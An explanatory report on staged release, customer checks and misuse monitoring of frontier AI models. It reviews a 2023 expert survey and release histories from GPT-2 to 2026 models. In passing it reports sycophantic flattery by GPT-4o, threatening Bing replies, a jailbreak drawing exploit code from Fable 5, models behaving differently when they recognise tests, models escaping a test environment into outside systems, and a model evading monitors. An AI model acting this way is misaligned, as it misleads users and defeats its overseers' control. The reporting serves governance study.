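# Staged release, customer checks and misuse monitoring of AI models: what experts endorsed in 2023 and what developers do now

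## What are these practices, and how strongly did experts back them in 2023?

Staged release, customer checks and misuse monitoring let a company control who uses an AI model and find out what they do with it. These practices mostly begin when other people start to use the model, after the developer has tested it or had outsiders audit it to learn what it can do. They matter most at frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train models at or near the highest capability of the time.

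How much control a developer has over a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and all use passes through servers that the developer or a partner controls. People reach a closed model through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to those servers and receive the model's answers. Because every request goes to the servers first, the developer can refuse it, record it or close the account behind it, which it can't do when someone runs a copy of the model on their own machine.

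Many developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a model on its contracts. But a customer can also use fine-tuning to weaken the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

In a staged release, the developer first offers a model to a few users, or for a few uses, and widens access as evidence of safety builds up. If something goes wrong early, fewer people have the model and the developer can still hold back wider release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, groups staged release with API access as release strategies because both leave a developer more options if misuse or unexpected harm appears.

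Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are familiar from banking. The developer verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend, before or while giving them access. Developers can also use these checks to decide who enters a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get.

Misuse monitoring is the automated and human review of a released model's use to find harmful activity. Much of the automated review is done by safety classifiers, smaller models that label requests or answers as permitted or harmful. Enforcement is the developer's response to a user who breaks its rules, ranging from a warning to a ban or a report to the police.

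These practices depend on one another. A developer learns little from the first stage of a release unless it monitors what the first users do. Banning a user achieves little if that person can open a new account soon afterwards, which is easier when the developer's identity checks are weak.

### The 2023 survey

In spring 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, a team at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked specialists what the leading AI companies should do about safety. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports their answers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The team used "AGI labs" to mean companies that say they aim to build such systems, and included Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research.

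The team invited 92 experts and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May. The survey had 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, of which 30 required an answer and 20 were optional. Respondents rated statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or chose "I don't know", which did not count towards the mean.

Four of the statements bear directly on access and use:

- **Monitoring systems and their uses.** Labs should "closely monitor deployed systems, including how they are used", and should also watch "what impact they have on society".
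- **Staged deployment**, the survey's name for staged release. Labs should "deploy powerful models in stages", starting with "a small number of applications and fewer users" before "gradually scaling up as confidence in the model's safety increases".
- **KYC screening.** Labs should carry out KYC screenings "before giving people the ability to use powerful models". This statement was optional, and 38 people answered it.
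- **Safety restrictions.** Labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment". The examples were limits on who can use a model, on how they can use it, and on whether it can reach the internet.

The table sets the answers beside those for the top-ranked statement, that labs should assess the risks of a powerful model before deploying it.

| Statement | Rank of 50 | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Share agreeing | Mean |
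|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1 | 47 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.90 |
| Safety restrictions | 4 | 42 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.80 |
| Monitoring systems and their uses | 6 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.75 |
| KYC screening | 30 | 17 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 86.8% | 1.35 |
| Staged deployment | 34 | 25 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 92.2% | 1.33 |

(These are the paper's response counts. A separate table of averages in the paper gives 38 respondents for staged deployment, which is a misprint: the mean of 1.33 follows from the answers of 51.)

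The experts agreed with nearly every statement on the list, so ranks of 30th and 34th do not indicate lukewarm support. The average statement scored 1.39, and only one of the 50, that labs should notify each other before deploying powerful models, failed to win a majority. The ranking mostly reflects how many respondents agreed strongly rather than somewhat. Nine in ten strongly agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment. About half strongly agreed with staged deployment, and nearly all the rest somewhat agreed.

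The twenty statements in the middle of the list, from 18th place to 37th, also have close scores, with means between 1.50 and 1.25. Staged deployment ties exactly with the statements on background checks for senior staff and on containing dangerous models, so it could equally be ranked 32nd. The gap of 0.02 between KYC and staged deployment is far smaller than the standard error of either mean, which is about 0.1. Two respondents who strongly disagreed with staged deployment also lowered its mean considerably, and without them it would have been 1.47. Monitoring's lead of about 0.4 over both KYC and staged deployment is too large to be explained by a couple of answers.

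Monitoring narrowly missed being one of the survey's headline results. *New Survey*, a June 2023 blog post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, listed five practices with "overwhelming expert support": pre-deployment risk assessments, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, safety restrictions, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The paper's abstract lists the same five. Red teaming, the last of them, scored 90 points among its 51 respondents. Monitoring scored 89, with the same 98.0% in agreement. If experts' support for monitoring got less notice than their support for audits and testing, that may be partly because the team ended its list at red teaming.

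The specific release practices scored lower than the general idea of safety restrictions, but the survey did not collect reasons. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements on deployment were too general, since the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. The same reasoning would explain the scores of two neighbouring statements, on open-sourcing (1.25) and API-only release (1.19).

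### What the survey left out

None of the 50 statements concerned banning abusive users or checking customers who fine-tune a model, so expert support for either can only be inferred from related statements. The closest to bans is the statement on safety restrictions, which mentions "who can use the model". But it covers several kinds of restriction, and a respondent could have agreed with it while thinking mainly of internet access. Another statement, which 96.1% agreed with, covered emergency response plans that might include "restricting access", but these plans are different from routinely closing abusive users' accounts.

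The inference is weaker for fine-tuning. Under one statement, labs should treat significant updates to a deployed model, including "additional fine-tuning", much like a new model and repeat the risk assessment. Among the experts, 80.4% agreed and an unusually high 13.7% disagreed. But this statement is about the altered model, not the customer who wants it altered. The statement on KYC screening does address customers, but it covered everyone who uses a powerful model and did not single out those who retrain one.

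Respondents could also propose their own practices. Two relevant proposals were to save logs of interactions with AI systems and to limit API access to "approved and vetted applications". Each came from a single person, so they show little about how widely experts supported these ideas.

### How much weight the results can bear

The team chose its experts by hand, first selecting sectors, then organisations and people within them, and then adding some individuals from elsewhere. Of the 51 who answered, 25 worked at AGI labs. Among the 33 who agreed to be named, eleven listed Google DeepMind as their employer, one listed Anthropic and none listed OpenAI.

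In May 2025 the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, reported that both evaluators rated it highly. They also disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. However, the first evaluator warned about "over-representation of safety-minded respondents" (*Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, 2025). The second noted some circularity, because the team had drawn some of its statements from what labs already did or planned to do, and had then asked lab employees, among others, whether labs should do these things.

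Schuett and colleagues accepted that their sample probably favoured people they knew, and that those who replied might differ from those who did not. They were less worried about its small size, because the field was small and the 92 included many of its leading figures. Lab staff were more favourable than others across the whole list, but the two groups hardly differed on these practices (1.72 against 1.82 for monitoring, 1.32 against 1.36 for staged deployment, and 1.43 against 1.38 for KYC), so the lab employees did not produce the result. However, both groups consist mostly of people interested in AI safety, so the comparison doesn't show how a sales director, or a start-up that builds its product on somebody else's model, would have answered.

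The circularity is harder to dismiss for monitoring and KYC. According to the paper, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already monitoring their systems in 2023, and OpenAI listed KYC among its recommended safety practices. Staff at those companies who endorsed these measures were partly approving what their employers already did or recommended.

A more basic problem is that the survey did not ask respondents to consider trade-offs. The first evaluator objected that the statements measured agreement in principle, and wondered whether people would still favour audits or red teaming if these delayed product releases considerably. The objection applies more strongly to staged release, which is a delay by design, and to KYC, which turns some paying customers away. The survey also did not specify when the practices should be in place, and the team acknowledged that some respondents may have taken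 "should" to mean now and others to mean some years later, as AGI approaches.

Schuett and colleagues called the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug", because once experts agree on the general idea, others can work out the details and turn them into standards. That is a fair defence of the survey's purpose, but agreement on a general idea limits how anyone can use the 92.2% figure. A developer that gives a model to a few testers for a week before opening it to everyone and one that keeps it from the public for six months have both deployed it in stages, and the survey answers don't distinguish between them.

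Some of the experts discussed trade-offs in a workshop of 21 people that the team held on 5 May 2023. One obstacle they named was that a lab might accept lower profits for more safety only if its rivals did the same. They also asked how a company can monitor use while respecting its users' privacy, a question they could not raise through the rating scale.

A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), fills some of these gaps. It asked 76 experts about 27 measures and let them explain their answers. The earlier survey asked what labs should do, while this one asked what would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The sample also differed, with only 7.9% of respondents working in industry. Even so, the ranking looks similar to the earlier one. Filtering of inputs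 and outputs, which the paper described as monitoring for dangerous requests and answers, was among the eight measures it singled out as priorities, with 51% to 84% agreement depending on the risk. Staged deployment and KYC were not among the eight. More respondents called KYC infeasible than any other measure, though only 9% did.

The comments suggest some reasons for the half-hearted answers of 2023. Supporters of staged deployment valued the chance to spot problems on a small scale, while doubters said that someone planning serious misuse could wait for the full release. Several respondents thought KYC would stop less sophisticated wrongdoers, but many doubted that it would stop states, and some worried about privacy and about shutting out legitimate users. This survey did include restrictions on fine-tuning, which respondents thought could help preserve a model's safeguards, though some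 were unsure that companies could recognise dangerous training data.

Banning users came up only in the pilot, where 15 people rated a longer list of measures. Restrictions on users with a record of misuse, including bans and slower access, were among the five lowest-rated. "Too easy to open new accounts", one participant wrote. Uuk and colleagues left the measure out of the main survey, so the closest thing to a direct expert verdict on bans comes from those 15 people. Participants in the main survey had to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Neither survey, then, measured what experts would want from a company acting alone and at its own expense.

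### Three grades of adoption

Expert support for a practice doesn't show that companies follow it, and companies announce more than they demonstrate. This report therefore uses three grades for the evidence of adoption. A practice is *documented* when public material shows it in operation, such as an identity check that customers have to pass or a report on accounts that the developer has closed. It is *stated* when the developer has only announced it. *No public evidence* means that public sources show neither the practice in operation nor an announcement of it.

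The grades describe the public record, so a documented practice may still work badly, and a company may follow a practice without any public evidence of it. For example, in 2023 Schuett and colleagues could not find a public statement from Anthropic that it monitored the use of its models, but they strongly suspected that it did.

The middle grade covers a wide range of promises, some of them very weak. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of these policies, quotes one in which the safeguards "may include" monitoring, account moderation and user verification. This wording doesn't commit the developer to any of them. The reviewers gave that framework 50% for how precisely it defined its measures and 25% for its case that they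 would be enough.

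## How does a staged release work, and what can it catch?

Developers use the time between the steps of a staged release to look for problems. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), an overview of release methods, cites monitoring for malicious users and researching potential harms as examples. Stages have no standard length, but substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

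Developers can hold back different things, and some steps are much easier to undo than others.

| What the developer stages | What it can learn before the next step | Can it reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | How people use and misuse a weaker version | Only if it has kept the weights |
| Number of users | Common failures, and uses that testers did not try | Yes, by closing access |
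| Kind of user | How vetted people and organisations use the model | Yes, by withdrawing approval |
| Permitted uses | Which applications attract misuse | Yes, though customers may have built products on them |
| Tools and autonomy | What the model does when it can act as well as answer | It can close access, but can't always undo the model's actions |
| Fine-tuning | Whether customers' training weakens the safeguards | Yes, if the altered models stay on its servers |
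| Weights | How others alter the model, but too late to withdraw it | No |

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size in 2019, publishing the weights of progressively larger versions. Discussion of staged release has since moved to closed models, for which the term "has no precise definition", according to *Staged release* by Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices.

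A developer can stage a release by kind of user, choosing who gets access as well as how many people do. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists models for security work, such as penetration testing, that customers can use only after separate approval. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, decide who may use each tier of models.

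Tools and autonomy make a failure more serious, because a model that can send emails or run code can do damage directly. Stein-Perlman suggested that developers first release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. But customers usually build their own scaffolding, so a developer can't simply withhold it. A reader of his post replied that rate limits, monitoring and terms of service can prevent some kinds of scaffolding, at least for a brief first stage.

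The weights come last because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers first, then an API, and the weights only once developers understand the model's safety better. Stability AI tried a similar sequence in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, its image generator. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, it first offered a hosted version, but the weights leaked after 12 days. (The weights of Meta's LLaMA language model leaked in 2023.)

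### GPT-2 and GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. It therefore released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest. The first, released in February, had 124 million parameters (also called weights). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

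*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI watched forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns during that time. The company found some people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and it saw no large-scale misuse.

In a test by researchers at Cornell University, readers found hand-picked fake news from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up study found a smaller gap between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This was useful evidence for the final decision because it suggested that releasing the largest version would make fake news only slightly more convincing.

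The results on detection were less reassuring. A simple detector could tell GPT-2's text from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. OpenAI later built a better detector that reached about 95% accuracy. However, when a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, an existing detector missed most of the output.

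OpenAI learned much less about its most dangerous potential users. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminal groups are hard to observe, and such groups don't usually plan on public forums. Students at two universities had reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI released the largest version, and one group had published a similar model. By then, OpenAI could not have kept the technology from a determined group by withholding its own model.

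With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and instead expanded in stages who could use the model and for what. It opened a private beta to approved customers in June 2020 and reviewed each application built on the model before it went live, considering how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI wanted to be able to adjust access if a model turned out to have harmful uses, and it also wanted the revenue (OpenAI, 2020). It ended the waitlist in November 2021, saying that progress on its safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021).

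OpenAI learned from the beta that some of its expectations were wrong. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company had prepared for risks such as political disinformation, but then stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers to make long misleading articles harder to produce. After a pilot study of longer texts, it concluded that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules.

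### Bing Chat

Microsoft launched its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot, in February 2023. It had been testing the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4, since late summer 2022, and testers had tried many times to break Bing itself. Microsoft still admitted users gradually from a waitlist. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that with fewer users, the company could discover how people used and misused the product and try to fix problems before a broader release.

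The preview revealed one such problem within a week. Microsoft's blog series *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of users gave the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. But it also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that the chatbot made threatening comments and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him.

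Microsoft then capped conversations at five turns, each a question and a reply, and users at 50 turns a day. Its data suggested that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A few days later, Microsoft wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions, and that the purpose of the preview was to find unusual uses. A first stage can do that, but Microsoft could have found this failure without the public's help, because a tester could easily have asked 15 questions in a row.

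### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also gave its GPT-4o update of April 2025 to a small group first, but the results were misleading. The company released the update to all ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

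OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good before launch. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the users' response.

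OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But when Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the problem. People in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily. OpenAI treated users' enjoyment of the flattery as a point in the update's favour, so a larger test group would probably not have helped.

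OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because GPT-4o was a closed model. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, so the rollback only partly solved the problem.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. In some cases it would also add an "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model and give feedback before launch.

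OpenAI had already seen a related danger during the GPT-3 beta in 2020, when its staff looked into Replika, a companion app that used its API, and some worried that emotionally vulnerable people were relying on the chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI got this warning from an early release, but five years later it was still not searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of psychological distress.

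### How much a clean first stage can rule out

Suppose that a developer gives a new model to a small group, and 100,000 sessions pass without a harmful event. Assume that each session has the same probability *p* of a harmful event and that the sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no events is then (1 − *p*)^100,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

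(1 − *p*)^100,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/100,000

For any large number *n* of clean sessions, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If the public then starts 100 million sessions a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean about 3,000 harmful events daily. The true rate may be far lower, but a first stage without a harmful event can't show that. To lower the upper bound to one event a day, the developer would need about 300 million sessions without a harmful event, which is three days of full public use.

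A small stage is much better at catching common failures than rare ones. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 sessions would appear about 100 times in the first 100,000. One that occurs in 1 of every million would have less than a 10% chance of appearing at all, yet would happen about 100 times a day after full release. These figures also assume that the developer notices every harmful event. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 100,000.

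The calculation also assumes that later users will behave like the early ones, which is unlikely if the developer has vetted the early ones. Suppose that no vetted tester seeks harmful help, but 1 in 10,000 public sessions comes from someone who does, and half of these attempts succeed. The first stage would produce no harmful events, but full release would produce 5,000 a day. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board could choose the early users, to cover a wider range of uses and to protect critics from losing access. This could help, but the board still would not knowingly choose criminals as early users.

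Developers can get more information from a small sample by measuring how close a model comes to failing. A model's answers vary, so a request that it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of this for each request, *q*, and converted it into a score, −log(−log *q*). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to predict how risky the riskiest request in a much larger set would be.

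Predictions for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests, based on tests of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. But the method assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, so it can't correct for a group of early users that leaves out the people most likely to cause harm.

### Is staging superfluous?

Stein-Perlman was sceptical about staging the release of closed models. He argued that few new models are much more capable than the best existing ones, so developers gain little by making the change from one to the next more gradual. He also thought staging would be unnecessary if a developer did everything else well, which meant finding dangerous capabilities before release, leaving a margin for error, making the model hard to trick, and monitoring requests and fine-tuning data for misuse.

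He answered that no company seemed to be doing all of this very well yet, and he expected staging to matter more once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. That point soon seemed closer. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argued that models had started to approach the risk thresholds companies had set, and in 2026 developers restricted access to some of their most capable models. There is also no settled method for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, suit such a fast-changing technology.

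Testing has improved, however, and can now reveal part of what a first stage of release would. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares this method with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. In 13 cases, a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The new method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in 7.

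Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises one. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all traditional tests as tests, but did so for only about 5% of replayed conversations.

The method still has large gaps. One of its predictions was 21 times too low, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also can't show what people will try with a more capable model. OpenAI still uses limited releases. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that tests had missed, so the company paused access until it had added safeguards.

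Stein-Perlman was also writing about misuse. Bing's behaviour in long chats and GPT-4o's flattery were mostly failures in ordinary use, and the measures he listed were not designed to catch them. Even for misuse, developers can only test for risks they have thought of, and during the GPT-3 beta OpenAI found several that it had not expected to be common. He is right, though, that staging can't replace the other safeguards. The rarest failures will appear only at full scale, when the developer has to rely on monitoring to find them.

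### Safety stages and other slow rollouts

A company may also widen access slowly because it lacks servers, is still working out a price or wants to build anticipation. It may end a stage early because a rival has launched a product. A waitlist looks the same to outsiders whatever the reason for it. Whether it serves safety depends on what the developer is looking for and whether a bad result would delay the next step.

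Developers sometimes stage a release for both safety and commercial reasons. In 2022 OpenAI gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL·E 2, an image generator, then added 1,000 people a week. It later expanded access to over a million people, and opened it to everyone that September. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits better filters and misuse detection for the final step, but also says that charging for the product "enabled" the jump to over a million users.

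Microsoft had a clear safety reason for Bing's waitlist, but gave different reasons for ending it. When it dropped the waitlist in May 2023, Microsoft (2023) credited "tremendous customer adoption, engagement and feedback". Adoption and engagement are evidence that a product is popular, not that it is safe. By June the company had also raised the turn limit to 30 per conversation, as Windows Central reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. The limit's purpose changed too, and in September OnMSFT, a Microsoft news site, quoted the company's Mikhail Parakhin calling it "more of a bot throttling mechanism" and a reminder to start a new conversation.

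OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was closer to a product trial than a safety stage. It limited how many people saw the new version at first, but the company was comparing thumbs-up ratings, preferences and patterns of use, none of which would have given it a reason to stop the release.

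## How were the most capable models of 2026 released?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model could find flaws in software, and write code to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

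OpenAI had already restricted access to a model in 2020, when it opened GPT-3 to approved customers first. But Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. Anthropic did not plan to open this model to the public. It hoped to offer later models of similar strength, which it calls "Mythos-class", once it could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the new safeguards first on a less capable Claude Opus model.

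### One model in two versions

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was for the Glasswing partners.

The difference between the two was the safety classifiers. When they detect that a request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The same happens with suspected distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, the public got practically the same performance as the Glasswing partners.

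The company released the model early with broad safeguards rather than wait for more precise ones. It diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough. It also planned to give a few biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry restrictions.

Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and had not found one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought ruling out such tricks was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect an attack before it spread.

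Anthropic also released Fable 5 in stages on its subscription plans, but because it was short of computing capacity. Subscribers were to have the model at no extra cost until 22 June, then pay for usage until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in the plans again. The US government interrupted this plan three days after the launch.

### The executive order and the June directive

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. It sets out how the government would vet frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the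 two can choose those partners together. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

The order's text puts the 30 days for vetting before the trusted-partner stage, so a model that went through both could take considerably longer than that to reach the public. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) instead described the vetting as happening up to a month before public release. An earlier version of the order reportedly allowed 90 days before lobbying shortened the period, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

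Federal agencies had until 1 August to design this voluntary framework, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls instead. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, and most of what is known about its terms comes from Anthropic.

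The dispute was about a jailbreak, found by researchers at Amazon, that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

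If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic has the most to gain from this comparison, though it also wrote that government researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

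Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, allowed Anthropic to give it to organisations on an approved list, along with their foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline for the time being. This order makes some sense if the government was mainly worried about who could reach the model, because a hundred known organisations are easier to keep track of than the public.

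The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the directive. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

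### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI started a restricted release of its own on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans for Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that group. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each of about 20 partners by name, which would have given officials a veto. The restricted stage lasted 13 days. OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration had approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026).

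OpenAI complained that such a process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and global partners, and said it should not become the long-term default. Its tests had not shown Sol building a complete working attack on the browsers Chromium and Firefox without help, so the model stayed below "Critical", the level of cyber capability at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. But OpenAI acknowledged that tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and it gave this uncertainty as its own reason for a cautious, phased release.

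### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reached the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

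The restricted stage lasted five days or less. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to selected organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. By 8 September businesses could get it through Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Such a short stage can reveal common failures but leaves little time to study them, so the weeks of delay beforehand probably did more for safety.

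OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, it relied largely on the model's training to refuse forbidden cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests with known kinds of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses more cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

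OpenAI did not hold Astra back over every bad test result. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI called for further research but released the model, arguing that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

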